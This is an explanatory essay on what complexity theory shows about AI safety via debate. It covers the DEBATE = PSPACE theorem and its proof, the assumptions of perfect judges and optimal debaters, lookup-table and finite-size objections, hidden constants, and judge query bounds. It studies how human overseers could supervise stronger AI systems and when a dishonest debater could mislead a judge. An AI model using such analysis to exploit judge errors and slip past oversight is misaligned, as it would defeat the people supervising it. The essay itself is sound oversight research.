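# What complexity theory can and cannot show about overseeing AI by debate

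## What does it mean to say that debate can settle every problem in PSPACE?

AI debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems that know more, or reason better, than the people in charge of them. Two systems argue for opposing answers to a question, and a judge, who may be a person or a weaker program, reads the exchange and decides who wins. Developers commonly train AI systems by having people rate the systems' answers, but this stops working once the raters cannot tell a good answer from a bad one. Proponents of debate hope that a judge who could neither find nor check the answer alone can still tell who won an argument about it.

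Irving, Christiano and Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Both debaters see the question and state an answer, then take turns making short statements up to a limit, after which the judge picks a winner. The game is zero-sum. Suppose the question is where to go on holiday, and Alice, the first debater, names Alaska while Bob names Bali. Alice objects that a passport for Bali would not arrive in time, and Bob replies that an express service takes two weeks. The judge hears nothing about beaches or climate, only the line of argument that the debaters think decides the question. Similarly, a novice at the board game Go cannot evaluate a master's opening move but can count the score once two masters have played the game out.

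The paper also contains a theorem about an idealised version of this game. People often shorten the theorem to "debate can solve PSPACE". Explaining that phrase requires some terms from computational complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how much time and memory it takes to solve problems.

### Problems, time and memory

A decision problem is a yes-or-no question with infinitely many possible inputs. "Is this whole number prime?" is a decision problem, and "Is 91 prime?" is a single case of it (the answer is no, since 91 is 7 × 13). The input length, usually written n, is the number of symbols needed to write the input down. For a number in binary, this is the number of bits, and 64 bits are enough to write any whole number up to about 1.8 × 10^19. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if the number of steps it takes on inputs of length n is at most some constant times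 a fixed power of n. At length 64, n^3 is 262,144, while 2^n is about 1.8 × 10^19. Doubling the length multiplies n^3 by eight but squares 2^n.

P is the class of decision problems that some polynomial-time algorithm can solve, such as testing whether a number is prime. NP is the class of problems whose yes-answers a polynomial-time algorithm can check, given the right evidence. *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post by the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow on the blog Computational Complexity, gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. The corresponding decision problem is to determine whether a given network contains a group of k mutual friends, for a given k. Nobody knows a fast way to find such a group, but anyone with a list of 300 names can check whether all 44,850 pairs are friends.

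PSPACE is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One such problem is deciding, given two numbers x and K, whether there are exactly K primes below x. A program can test every number below x in turn and keep a running count, reusing the same memory for each test. This takes little memory but an enormous amount of time. PSPACE contains P because, as Quanta Magazine's *For Algorithms, a Little Memory Outweighs a Lot of Time* (2025) explains, a fast algorithm has no time to fill much memory. It also contains NP, since a program can try every possible piece of evidence in turn and erase its memory in between.

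Results about these classes are asymptotic, meaning that they describe how the resources needed to solve a problem, such as time or memory, grow as inputs get longer, ignoring constant factors. An algorithm that takes a billion times n steps on inputs of length n still counts as polynomial. The results are also worst-case, so they cover every input of a given length, including the hardest. Fortnow points out on the blog Computational Complexity that such results can be a loose guide to practice. An algorithm showing that P equals NP could be too slow for anyone to use, and existing software might handle the cases people care about well even if P differs from NP.

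A problem can get much faster algorithms and still not be known to be in P, the class of problems solvable in polynomial time. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic found faster algorithms for 3-SAT, the standard NP problem of assigning true or false to n variables so that every three-part clause in a list is true. Strassle and Subercaseaux (2026), in *Simulating Nondeterministic Turing Machines in Subexponential Deterministic Time*, give the running time as 2^(O(n/√log n)) when the number of clauses is proportional to n. The O hides a constant of unstated size in the exponent. This running time grows more slowly than 2^(cn) for every positive c, which refuted a conjecture that theorists had relied on since 1999. It still grows faster than any polynomial, so the new algorithms do not put 3-SAT in P.

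### The theorem and its proof

In Theorem 1, Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm H, which reads the question and the debaters' statements and returns one bit. They prove that for any problem in PSPACE there is an H for which optimal play, in a debate with polynomially many statements, gives the correct answer on every input. Optimal play means that each debater always makes the best possible move, however much computation it takes to find.

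The easiest way to understand this claim is to start with no debate and add statements one at a time. Alice argues that the answer to the question, q, is "yes".

| Statements before the verdict | The answer is "yes" when | Class |
|---|---|---|
| None | H(q) is true | P |
| One, by Alice | there is an x that makes H(q, x) true | NP |
| Two, by Alice and then Bob | there is an x such that, for all y, H(q, x, y) is true | Σ₂P |
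| A fixed number k, in turn | "there is" and "for all" alternate k times | ΣₖP |
| A number that grows polynomially with the length of q | the alternation grows with the question | PSPACE |

Every "for all" comes from Bob's moves. Alice's x wins only if no reply by Bob defeats it, and an optimal Bob will find a defeating reply if one exists. The classes written with Σ are levels of the polynomial hierarchy. Its first level is NP, and the whole hierarchy lies inside PSPACE.

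The two-line proof starts from the textbook fact that, for any problem in PSPACE, one can write the condition for a "yes" as a polynomially long formula that alternates "there is" and "for all" and ends with a polynomial-time test. The formula then becomes a game in which Alice chooses the value at each "there is" and Bob chooses the value at each "for all". When they have chosen every value, the judge runs the test. If the formula is true, Alice can win whatever Bob chooses, and if it is false, Bob can win whatever Alice chooses.

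A simple example uses three true-or-false variables. The claim is that there is an x such that, for every y, there is a z for which "x or y" is true and y differs from z. Alice defends the claim by setting x to true. Bob then picks y, Alice sets z to the opposite of y, and the judge confirms that the condition holds. If Alice had to choose z before Bob chose y, Bob could set y equal to z and she would lose. In both games, the judge only has to put three values into a short expression. With a hundred variables there would be about 1.3 × 10^30 possible assignments, but the judge would still check only one.

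Most of the result comes from the textbook fact, which is proved by repeatedly halving a program's run. Leaving aside some bookkeeping, a program with m bits of memory has at most 2^m distinct memory states, so it either halts within 2^m steps or repeats a state and loops forever. The program gets from state A to state B in 2^m steps exactly when there is a midpoint state M such that, for both halves of the run, A to M and M to B, the program completes that half in 2^(m-1) steps. Each halving therefore adds one "there is" and one "for all". After m rounds the dispute concerns a single step, which anyone can check against the program's rules. For a program with a thousand bits of memory, a dispute over a run of 2^1000 steps takes a thousand rounds, each with a thousand-bit snapshot of the memory.

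Irving and colleagues describe the same procedure as a debate about a simulation. Alice gives the state halfway through, Bob picks the half he says is wrong, and they repeat with that half. They note that this works only for deterministic simulations. If the simulation is random, Alice could choose the noise so that each step looks plausible but the final state is wildly improbable. The theorem holds again if the question specifies the random numbers, but Irving and colleagues doubt that real systems could learn to play the resulting game.

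PSPACE also contains every problem that debates of this kind can settle. A program with polynomial memory can work out who wins by exploring the possible debates one at a time and erasing its work as it goes, which is why the paper writes the result as an equation, DEBATE = PSPACE.

### Counting primes by debate

Prime counting is the paper's main worked example. There are six primes below 16: 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13. Suppose Alice claims there are seven. She must split her total between 0 to 7 and 8 to 15, and since the two counts have to add up to seven, at least one is false. She gives four for the lower half, which is correct, and three for the upper half, where the true count is two. Bob challenges the upper half. Alice then gives one for 8 to 11, which is correct, and two for 12 to 15, which is false. Bob challenges the second range, and she gives one for 12 to 13, which is correct, and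 one for 14 to 15, which is false. Bob challenges again, and she has to name the prime. She names 15, the judge finds that it is 3 × 5, and Alice loses after four halvings and one primality test. If she had claimed six at the start, she could have given the true count for every range, and none of Bob's challenges would have worked.

The game takes 64 halvings for numbers of up to 64 bits. The judge checks 64 additions, on numbers of about twenty digits or fewer, and tests one number for primality. Checking the count directly would require testing about 1.8 × 10^19 numbers, which would take nearly 600 years at a billion tests a second.

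That comparison somewhat overstates debate's advantage, because nobody who wanted the count would test every number. The best algorithm that Irving and colleagues cite takes roughly 2^(n/2) steps. At 64 bits, ignoring constant factors, that is about 4.3 billion steps, which an ordinary computer can do without any debate. Debate's advantage is much larger for longer numbers. At 256 bits, the same formula gives 3.4 × 10^38 steps, while debate needs 256 halvings.

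Bob still has to count primes over huge ranges himself, because to challenge the right half he has to know which of Alice's counts is false. If he had challenged the lower half in the small game, where her count of four was correct, Alice could have told the truth from then on. She would have passed the judge's test, and the judge would have accepted her false total of seven.

### What the proof takes for granted

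The proof depends on five conditions.

1. The debaters have unlimited computing power. The polynomial limit applies to the judge alone, and a debater's best move may take exponentially long to find.
2. Both debaters play optimally. As Bob's slip shows, one wrong challenge can reverse the verdict even when the judge does everything right.
3. The judge makes no mistakes. H is an algorithm that returns the correct bit for every possible debate, which leaves no room for a judge who errs now and then.
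4. The question is already a formal predicate: a statement form with an exact yes-or-no value on every input, fixed before the debate begins. "There are exactly K primes below x" qualifies. "Should we interview Eve?", which Irving and colleagues use to illustrate the kind of question they have in mind, does not.
5. Someone chooses the judge's procedure to fit the problem. The judge for prime counting adds numbers and tests for primality; the judge for Go applies the rules and counts the score. Theorem 1 supplies a judge for each problem, which is a weaker promise than one judge for all of them.

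A single judge can preside over all of these debates if each question is first converted into a formula that alternates "there is" and "for all". Deciding whether such a formula is true is a PSPACE-complete problem, meaning that it is in PSPACE and that every other PSPACE problem can be converted into it in polynomial time. The judge then only has to put values into the formula and work out whether the result is true.

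The conversion is mechanical, and the judge could do it without trusting either debater. But a person first has to supply a program that solves the problem in polynomial memory, or an equally exact definition of the problem. A program for counting primes takes ten lines of code, but nobody has written one for deciding whether to interview Eve, or knows what it would contain. If the debaters supplied the program or definition, they could choose which question they were debating.

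### More than the judge could do alone

Theorem 1 would remain true if P and PSPACE were the same class, so it does not prove that debate lets a judge settle questions the judge could not settle alone. People usually cite it for that further point. If the classes were the same, the judge could already answer every PSPACE question alone in polynomial time, and debate would not expand that set of questions. Irving and colleagues also compare debate with a judge who checks evidence from a single AI system, a method that can settle the problems in NP. Debate can settle more problems than this method only if NP differs from PSPACE, which is a stronger claim than P differing from PSPACE.

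Both claims were still unproved in early December 2026. In *Simulating Time With Square-Root Space* (2025), Ryan Williams of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology explains that proving the weaker one would require finding a problem that needs only memory proportional to n and showing that, for every constant k, no algorithm solves it in n^k steps. His theorem proves this for k up to roughly 2, which Quanta Magazine describes as the first progress on the question in fifty years.

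The AI-written proofs of 2026 have not settled whether P differs from PSPACE. In November Anthropic and OpenAI proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP, but Fortnow writes in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that the result provides no technique strong enough to separate the traditional classes. He adds that nobody knows whether polynomial-time algorithms can compute the functions in #P, the class of counting problems that includes prime counting. So even in the worked example, debate's advantage over a lone judge depends on the absence of a known fast algorithm. (Irving and colleagues state that #P is strictly smaller than PSPACE, which is also unproved.) No one has proved that P equals PSPACE either. Such a proof would also show that P equals NP, and Fortnow still listed that question as open on 3 December.

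A proof that P ≠ NP would also establish the weaker claim that P ≠ PSPACE, because NP lies inside PSPACE. Experts disagree about how near such a proof is. Fortnow does not expect to see one in his lifetime, whether by a human or a machine. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, put his confidence that P ≠ NP at 96%. A day later, in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, Aaronson (2026) wrote that he felt for the first time that a proof was not far off. Anyone who gives P ≠ NP a probability of 96% must give P ≠ PSPACE at least 96%. P ≠ PSPACE is probably the safest of the assumptions needed for the theorem to bear on real oversight.

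### "Analogies only"

Irving and colleagues call their complexity arguments "analogies only" and say they do not expect practical machine learning to achieve all of PSPACE. They conclude that, in principle, a debate system could be limited only by the capacity of the models and people's ability to train them, and not by the judge's feedback. They base the method's usefulness on a different claim, that lying in a debate is harder than refuting a lie, and they treat whether this holds in each setting as an empirical question.

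"AI safety via debate" draws a stronger claim from the theorem when it discusses judges who favour what they already believe. It says the PSPACE argument indicates a threshold of judging ability beyond which, in practice, only the debaters' capacity limits debate. Such a threshold may exist, but Theorem 1 does not establish it. The proof assumes that the judge, H, is exact, and it does not show how far a judge can fall short of that before the verdicts go wrong.

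## What can a statement about ever longer inputs say about a question of fixed size?

Theorem 1 covers decision problems, which have infinitely many possible inputs. A company that uses debate to supervise an AI system will only ever ask a finite number of questions, all shorter than some maximum length. Strictly speaking, the theorem implies nothing about those questions, and neither does any other statement about which complexity class a problem belongs to.

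The argument for this uses a lookup table. Only finitely many inputs fit within any maximum length N, so there is a program that contains a table of the right answers to all of them. The program only has to read the question and find the entry, which takes at most a fixed amount of time. Keeping a PSPACE-complete problem's answers up to length N and changing all later answers to "no" produces a problem in P. Similarly, an easy problem becomes uncomputable if its answers beyond length N are replaced with ones that no program can compute. Membership in a complexity class therefore depends entirely on what happens as inputs keep getting longer.

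For a single yes-or-no question, the table has one entry. Either the program that always prints "yes" or the program that always prints "no" is correct, and both are very fast.

For a judge facing questions of up to 1,000 bits, the table would have about 2 × 10^301 entries. Nobody could build it or know what to write in it. But the definition of P doesn't limit a program's length or require that anyone be able to find the program, so by that definition a judge doesn't need debaters for questions of this size.

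*Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (Aaronson, 2011) applies the same argument to whether a computer could converse like a person. Aaronson assumes that two people exchange at most 10^20 bits before one of them concludes that the other is conscious. A table could list every possible conversation up to that length, with the person's next remark beside each. The table would not fit in the observable universe, but it is finite, so a program containing it exists in the mathematical sense. Aaronson infers that anyone who thinks computers cannot pass as human has to argue about the resources a program would need. He adds in a footnote that it may not make sense to ask how those resources grow, because people have a finite capacity for conversation.

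The same doubt applies to debates before a human judge. Someone who reads 250 words a minute, eight hours a day, for fifty years gets through about 2.2 billion words. In Theorem 1, the debate can keep growing with the question, but no human judge could follow a debate longer than that.

### One chessboard and all chessboards

Each of the 64 squares on a chessboard is empty or holds one of twelve kinds of piece. That allows at most 13^64 arrangements, or fewer than 10^74 positions once we include whose turn it is, the castling rights and any en passant capture. A table could list the result of perfect play from every position, and chess programs already use such tables for endings with seven or fewer pieces. With the full table, a program could in principle evaluate any position in constant time. By that measure, ordinary chess would be an easier problem than sorting a list of names, which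 takes longer as the list grows.

Theorists generalize chess to an n-by-n board so that the problem can grow harder. Given a position on such a board, the problem is to decide whether White can force a win. Aaronson reports that Fraenkel and Lichtenstein proved this problem complete for EXP, the class of problems solvable in exponential time. EXP is known to be larger than P, so no polynomial-time program can solve the problem for boards of every size. If the rules limit the number of moves to a polynomial in n, the problem is PSPACE-complete and Theorem 1 applies, since the debaters can play out the game while the judge enforces the rules. Without that limit, a game may last exponentially many moves, and debates with polynomially many statements can settle the problem only if PSPACE equals EXP, which nobody has proved or ruled out.

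None of this strictly applies to the 8-by-8 board, but people do reason from the family of n-by-n boards to that single board. Fraenkel (2006) rejects the common explanation that chess is hard because it has so many possible moves, since moderately sized games of nim have more and nim has an easy winning strategy. In nim, players take turns removing counters from one of several heaps, and whoever takes the last counter wins. Writing the heap sizes in binary, one under another, shows who can win. The player about to move loses against perfect play exactly when every column has an even number of 1s, as with heaps of 3, 5 and 6. Fraenkel thinks it rather unlikely that chess also has an easy strategy that nobody has found, notably because n-by-n chess is EXP-complete.

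The EXP-completeness result rules out a strategy like the one for nim, which works the same way at every size, but not a trick that depends on some peculiarity of the 8-by-8 board. To reach his conclusion, Fraenkel must also assume something like this: an easy strategy for ordinary chess would probably extend to larger boards. That assumption is plausible, but it is a judgement about chess and doesn't follow from the theorem.

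### Scaling limits and resource limits

Using a complexity class to model a person creates a similar gap. In the 2020 post *Alignment proposals and complexity classes*, Evan Hubinger sorts methods of supervising AI by the problems they could solve under ideal conditions. Hubinger assumes that the human overseer can reliably solve any problem in P but nothing beyond it.

One commenter called this assumption "pretty wrong". The commenter wrote that people can solve any satisfiability problem with fewer than ten clauses, even though satisfiability in general is NP-complete, meaning it is at least as hard as every other problem in NP. Yet people cannot multiply a trillion numbers together, even though that problem is in P. The commenter concluded that complexity classes impose scaling limits, whereas humans have resource limits.

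A scaling limit restricts how fast the work needed to solve a problem may grow as its input gets longer. A resource limit is a fixed amount of something, such as hours or sheets of paper. Small satisfiability problems are easy because they have so few clauses. If each clause names three different variables, it rules out one-eighth of the possible assignments, so seven clauses can't rule out all of them. With eight or nine clauses, a person has only a few combinations to consider. Multiplying a trillion numbers at ten seconds per multiplication would take about 317,000 years, and ten seconds is far too short once the running product has thousands of digits.

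Strictly, only the multiplication example contradicts Hubinger's assumption, because satisfiability with a fixed limit on the number of clauses is technically in P, as the commenter acknowledged. Another commenter gave a similar example to the multiplication one: sorting is in P, but no human can sort a list of 3^^^3 values. Written out, 3^^^3 is a tower of more than seven trillion 3s, each the exponent of the one below.

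The same commenter described a case in which an AI system outperforms people without solving anything outside P. Suppose that nobody has a good program for estimating the aerodynamic efficiency of a wind turbine design, and an AI system invents a new equation-solving method and runs it. The problem could always be solved without exponential computation, but nobody had written the program. Debate is meant to help an engineer who has to decide whether to trust the answer, yet the engineer and the AI system are both working on a problem in P. Comparing P with PSPACE doesn't capture this kind of gap between them, which may well be the more common kind.

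Aaronson also doubts that people can efficiently solve every problem in P. Testing whether a number is prime is in P, but the reasons are quite sophisticated. A person could work through the algorithm with pencil and paper, but Aaronson asks why pencil and paper should be allowed if a computer is not. Modeling a human judge as a polynomial-time algorithm doesn't settle which tools the judge may use, and that choice can change how much the judge can compute by a factor of billions.

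### Why growth rates are still evidence

Aaronson lists the finite-size objection first among the common criticisms of complexity theory. He accepts that asymptotic statements need not imply anything about the input lengths people care about, and that no finite amount of data can confirm or refute them, but he still thinks they deserve weight.

Aaronson argues in part that it is hard to make sense of difficulty without a family of questions. He borrows an example from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker. Most people can confirm that 43 × 37 = 1591, but few could give the prime factors of 1591, although the two questions have the same content. Aaronson argues that knowing an answer usually means knowing a method for questions of that kind, and people can know a fast method for multiplying without knowing one for factoring. Similarly, when people worry that a debate judge could not answer a question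 alone, they mean that the judge has no workable method for such questions. Learning that some program prints the right answer to this one question would not reassure them.

The rest of Aaronson's case is that polynomial time has matched "efficient in practice", and exponential time "inefficient in practice", so often that theorists became comfortable treating them as the same. Multiplying two n-digit numbers by the school method takes about n² steps, while the best factoring method he cites takes about 2^(n^(1/3)), and much of the cryptography on the internet depends on that difference. Sometimes efficient practice came first. People solved linear programming problems and tested numbers for primality efficiently for years before theorists proved that both problems are in P.

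An exponential-time algorithm could be faster in practice than a polynomial-time one. Aaronson compares an algorithm that takes 1.00000001^n steps with one that takes n^10000, where n is the length of the input. For an input of a million symbols, the formulas give about one step for the exponential algorithm and 10^60000 for the polynomial one. The polynomial algorithm becomes faster only when the input is longer than about 31 trillion symbols. Algorithms like these rarely turn up, and Aaronson lists the reason among the questions that still need an explanation.

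He concludes that the burden of proof is on anyone who rejects what the best available theory implies. Someone who thinks quantum computers will never be useful, for example, might argue that quantum mechanics is wrong, that fast classical algorithms exist for the same problems, or that the constant factors are too large. Each of these is a definite claim that could turn out to be false. It is fair to ask a sceptic about debate to be just as specific about which step fails at realistic sizes. The sceptic might argue, for instance, that the judge's share of the work is too large or that the judge could have managed without the debaters.

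This is a good reply to someone who dismisses Theorem 1 only because it is asymptotic, but it is weaker as an argument for debate. The track record comes from algorithms that people chose to write and ran on computers, often on inputs of many sizes. Protocols in which a person reads an argument and gives a verdict have no comparable record, so there is less reason to expect their growth rates to be a good guide.

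### A bound that holds at 610 symbols

Some asymptotic proofs are detailed enough to yield a statement about one particular input size. Stockmeyer and Meyer give an example in *Cosmological Lower Bound on the Circuit Complexity of a Small Problem*, which first appeared in Stockmeyer's 1974 thesis. They start with the objection that people only need to solve a finite part of any problem. If a problem takes c^n steps and c is barely above 1, the number of steps may become impractical only for enormously long inputs. So they set out to find the input length at which the bound begins to matter for one problem.

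The problem is to decide whether sentences in a certain formal language are true. The sentences are about whole numbers and finite sets of them. One true sentence, in English, is "for every finite set there is a number that is not in it".

Stockmeyer and Meyer measure a problem's difficulty by the number of gates a circuit needs to solve it, where each gate computes a simple function of two bits. They don't measure time because a program can solve any finite problem quickly by looking up the answers in a table. A circuit has to contain any table it uses, so counting gates includes the gates needed to store the answers.

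They prove that a circuit that gives the right verdict on every sentence of up to 610 symbols must have more than 10^125 gates. They estimate that the known universe could hold at most 10^125 tightly packed protons. The language has 63 symbols, each of which fits in six bits, so the input is only 3,660 bits long. *P=NP* (2017), a blog post about circuit bounds, points out that this almost fits into two tweets.

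There are 2^(2^m) ways to assign "yes" or "no" to every string of m bits, far more than there are circuits of moderate size, so some assignments need enormous circuits. The proof lists the assignments in dictionary order and takes the first one that no circuit below a chosen size can compute. A fairly short sentence in the language can define this assignment and assert that it gives "yes" to a particular string. If a small circuit could determine whether any such sentence is true, a slightly larger one could compute the assignment, which contradicts how it was chosen. Stockmeyer and Meyer compare this to the Berry paradox, in which the phrase "the least integer not nameable in fewer than nineteen syllables" names that integer in eighteen.

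Because they kept track of every symbol, their general theorem gives a figure for other lengths too:

| Maximum sentence length, in symbols | Number of gates needed |
|---|---|
| 482 | more than 4 × 10^9 |
| 500 | more than 3 × 10^26 |
| 550 | more than 10^66 |
| 610 | more than 10^125 |

The theorem gives no bound for inputs shorter than 482 symbols. Of those symbols, 459 are a fixed overhead, the kind of constant that asymptotic notation leaves out. Beyond 482 symbols, each extra symbol multiplies the required number of gates by roughly ten. Allowing the circuit to use random bits and to be wrong up to a third of the time makes little difference. At 614 symbols, such a circuit still needs more than 10^125 gates.

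This answers the lookup-table objection for one problem at one size, since no table for these sentences could fit in the universe, however cleverly someone compressed it. Stockmeyer and Meyer believe that most of the exponential lower bounds in the literature would yield similar results. (They could not show that more than a tiny fraction of the sentences are hard.)

However, their result does not directly support debate. The problem of judging these sentences lies far outside PSPACE, so the debates in Theorem 1 cannot settle it either. For the problems that debate can settle, the method has no proof of hardness to start from, because nobody has proved that any problem in PSPACE lies outside P. Stockmeyer and Meyer reported in 2002 that the best lower bounds for problems in NP, with no restriction on the circuit, were about 3n gates. For a 3,660-bit input, that is about 11,000 gates, which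 is too few to rule out a practical circuit.

### Constants, a size and a budget

Applying a result about a complexity class to real questions requires explicit constants, an input size and a model of the judge's resources. Suppose that a judge must read c × n^k words to decide a debate about a question of n words, and can read 120,000 words in a working day. If c is 1 and k is 2, the judge can handle questions of up to 346 words in a day. If c is 100 and k is still 2, the limit falls to 34 words. If c is 1 and k is 3, it is 49 words. The amount of reading is polynomial in n in all three cases, so Theorem 1 does not distinguish between them.

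The claim that the judge needs the debate also depends on how much computation the same judge would need to answer alone. Nobody can prove a useful lower bound on that amount for problems in PSPACE. The alternatives are to compare debate with the best known method or to test how well judges answer the questions without the debate.

In prime counting, how much the debate helps depends on how much computation the judge can do. An ordinary computer can do the 64-bit count, so a judge who owns one does not need the debate at this size. A judge with only pencil and paper would gain a great deal from it, because that judge could never count the primes alone but could check the debate's 64 additions in an afternoon and, with much more patience, test whether the last number is prime.

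## How large are the costs that the notation hides?

An algorithm takes O(n²) steps if there is a constant c such that, on every sufficiently long input of length n, it takes at most c × n² steps. The notation leaves out the size of c, and "polynomial" leaves out the exponent as well. To find out how much a judge would have to read, we must therefore pick a particular debate and count.

The prime-counting debate is short, but it works only because the counts for the two halves of a range add up to the total. For an arbitrary computation, the debaters need the more general midpoint debate, which uses snapshots of the program's memory.

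### A million bits of memory

If a program has s bits of memory, a dispute over its longest possible run takes about s rounds. Each round includes an s-bit snapshot of the memory, so the transcript is about s² bits long.

| Program's memory | Length of transcript | Reading time at 1,000 bits a second |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 bits | 10^6 bits | 17 minutes |
| 1 million bits | 10^12 bits | 32 years |
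| 1 megabyte (8 million bits) | 6.4 × 10^13 bits | 2,000 years |
| 1 gigabyte (8 billion bits) | 6.4 × 10^19 bits | 2 billion years |

A million bits is only 125 kilobytes, much smaller than a typical phone photo. The reading speed is also generous, since a person reading 250 words a minute, at eight bits per character, takes in about 200 bits a second.

These figures are for the longest possible runs. A program with a million bits of memory that stops within 2^40 steps (about 1.1 trillion) needs only 40 rounds, or 40 million bits, which would take eleven hours to read. The judge can also skip most of the transcript, because Bob's choices, at one bit per round, identify the two snapshots on either side of the disputed step, and no other snapshot affects the verdict. Even for the longest run, the judge needs to read only about three million bits, which takes 50 minutes.

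### One faulty gate

In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) investigate how much a judge can skip in this way. They define the Debate Query Complexity of a yes-or-no function as the smallest number of bits that a judge must read, from the question and the transcript together, to be sure of the right verdict when the honest debater plays optimally. The judge can choose each bit based on the bits already read.

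Their main tool is cross-examination, which three of them had already used in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023). They treat the computation as a circuit, a network of gates that each turn two bits into one. If Alice is arguing for "no", the debate goes like this:

1. Alice writes down a value for every gate, including the one that gives the final answer.
2. Bob names a gate whose value, he says, does not follow from its two inputs. If Alice has written "yes" for the final answer, he can simply point to that.
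3. The judge reads the number of the gate, looks up Alice's values for it and its two inputs, and checks whether they fit.

A circuit with four gates can determine whether at least two of the bits a, b and c are 1. Gate 1 is "a and b", gate 2 is "a or b", gate 3 is "c and gate 2", and gate 4, the output, is "gate 1 or gate 3". If a and c are 1 and b is 0, the right answer is "yes". To defend "no", Alice has to write 0 for gate 4, and Bob will catch her there unless she also writes 0 for gate 3. Since c is 1, gate 3 can only be 0 if gate 2 is 0, but gate 2 is "1 or 0", which is 1. Alice can move the false step to a different gate but can't remove it. In any circuit, the earliest gate to which she gives a wrong value has correct inputs, so Bob can always name that gate.

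Naming one gate takes log₂(size) bits, where size is the number of gates. The judge then reads three more bits, for a total of log₂(size) + 3. For the four-gate circuit, that is five bits, two more than the judge would need to read a, b and c and work out the answer alone. For a circuit with 2^40 gates, it is 43 bits.

Alice, however, has to write 2^40 gate values, or about 1.1 × 10^12 bits. A program writing a billion bits a second would finish in 18 minutes, but a debater composing an argument at 1,000 bits a second would need 35 years.

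Brown-Cohen and colleagues also describe a debate in which nobody writes out the whole computation. The debaters trace a path from the output gate back to the question. At each "and" gate, Alice picks an input that she says is 0, and at each "or" gate, Bob picks an input that he says is 1. The path ends at one bit of the question, which the judge looks up. The judge reads one bit for each level of the circuit and one more at the end. If the 2^40 gates form 100 levels, the debaters write 100 bits and the judge reads 101. If they form a million levels, the judge reads about a million bits, and cross-examination takes the judge far less work.

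### Cross-examining the judge's own work

The same trick works on the judge. In any debate with a polynomial-time judge, the judge's procedure is a circuit with m gates. After the debate, Alice can write out the value of every gate and Bob can name a faulty one, so a new judge only has to read log(m) + 3 bits. If m is c × n^k, then log(m) is k × log(n) + log(c), so the exponent k becomes a multiplier and even a huge constant c adds only a little. If checking the whole transcript for the program with a million bits of memory takes a circuit of 10^13 gates, the new judge reads 47 bits instead of reading for 32 years.

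Brown-Cohen and colleagues use this argument to prove that the functions with a Debate Query Complexity of O(log n) are exactly those in PSPACE/poly. This class extends PSPACE by allowing the program to use a polynomially long string of advice, which must be the same for all questions of a given length.

No judge can read much less than this. A judge who reads at most q bits, choosing each based on the bits already read, can reach fewer than 2^q different positions across all possible debates. If the answer depends on every bit of an n-bit question, the judge must be able to reach all n of those bits, so q must be at least log(n). For a million-bit question, that is 20 bits. Letting the judge choose positions at random and be wrong up to a third of the time lowers the bound by only three bits.

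For a million-bit question, Brown-Cohen and colleagues give a lower bound of about 20 queries. Their upper bound is 43 if the judge's circuit has n² gates and 83 if it has n⁴, and the theorem does not fix the exponent. Their conclusion that such a question requires only around 20 queries, however complex the problem, therefore uses the lower bound. The true number for a given problem may well be close to 20, and even a slightly higher lower bound would be hard to prove. Showing that some problem in NP needs log(n) + 6 bits would also show that it needs circuits of at least 8n gates, and the best such bound they cite is about 5n. The gap matters little in practice, since even 83 bits is very little to read.

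### What 43 bits leave out

The number of bits read is a poor measure of a person's effort. To check gate number 731,204,118, the judge has to know whether it is an "and" or an "or" and which two gates feed into it. Debate Query Complexity does not count the work of finding this out, because it takes the circuit as known. A table listing two 40-bit addresses for each of 2^40 gates would fill about 11 terabytes. Many circuits are regular enough that a short rule can replace the table, but then someone has to write the rule and the judge has to trust it.

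The measure also treats all steps as equally easy. Anyone can check an "and" gate in a second, but in a debate about a company's accounts, the disputed step might be whether a certain payment was a loan, which could take an accountant a week to check. Some papers on debate instead count how many times the judge has to consult human judgement. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* reduces this number to O(1), meaning that it does not grow with the computation, and *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) also aims to keep it small. This number is closer to what an employer would pay for, but it does not include how long each consultation takes.

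The logarithmic bound also does not account for errors by the judge. The verdict depends on one gate number and three values, so a judge who misreads a single bit can reverse it. The definition also allows the debaters unlimited computing power and sets no limit on how much they write. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list as open questions whether the bound holds when the debaters are limited and whether debates between real language models show anything like it.

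### Matrix multiplication

Hidden constants can keep a theoretical improvement out of use for decades. A well-known example is the multiplication of two n-by-n matrices, or tables of numbers. The schoolbook method uses n multiplications for each of the n² entries in the answer, so it needs n³ in all, or eight for two-by-two matrices. According to Quanta Magazine (2021), Volker Strassen reportedly set out in 1969 to prove that eight was the minimum, but found a way to use seven. The entries can themselves be matrices, so his method works on larger matrices too. Each doubling of n multiplies the number of multiplications by seven instead of eight, so it grows as about n^2.81.

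Theorists have been lowering the exponent ever since. *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (Pass, 2026) traces it down to 2.3712 in 2026, then to below 2.258 in a paper that OpenAI released in September, and then to 9/4 in October. On 24 November, OpenAI released a proof that 9/4 is the exact value, which means that no method can have a lower exponent. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) explains the proof.

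| Method | Exponent | n^exponent when n = 1,024 | Do computers use it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schoolbook | 3 | 1.07 billion | Yes, in most software |
| Strassen, 1969 | 2.81 | 282 million | Sometimes, for large matrices |
| Best before September 2026 | 2.3712 | 13.7 million | No |
| OpenAI, October 2026 | 2.25 | 5.9 million | No |

The first two figures are actual counts of multiplications. The last two leave out the constants, and no known method comes close to them at this size.

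OpenAI's October proof did not explicitly construct an algorithm. Pass supplied one, which he calls "galactic" because its constants are enormous. Like Strassen, he starts with a fixed procedure for multiplying matrices cut into a v-by-v grid of blocks and applies it repeatedly. Strassen's v is 2, but by a rough calculation from the parameters in Pass's proof, v has to exceed 10^60 before Pass's procedure takes less work than the schoolbook method. A matrix with that many rows would have far more entries than there are atoms in the observable universe.

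Even Strassen's method has hidden overhead. It uses 18 additions where the schoolbook method uses four, so if additions count as much as multiplications, it is faster only for matrices with more than about 15 rows. In real software the threshold is usually hundreds or thousands of rows, because moving data also takes time.

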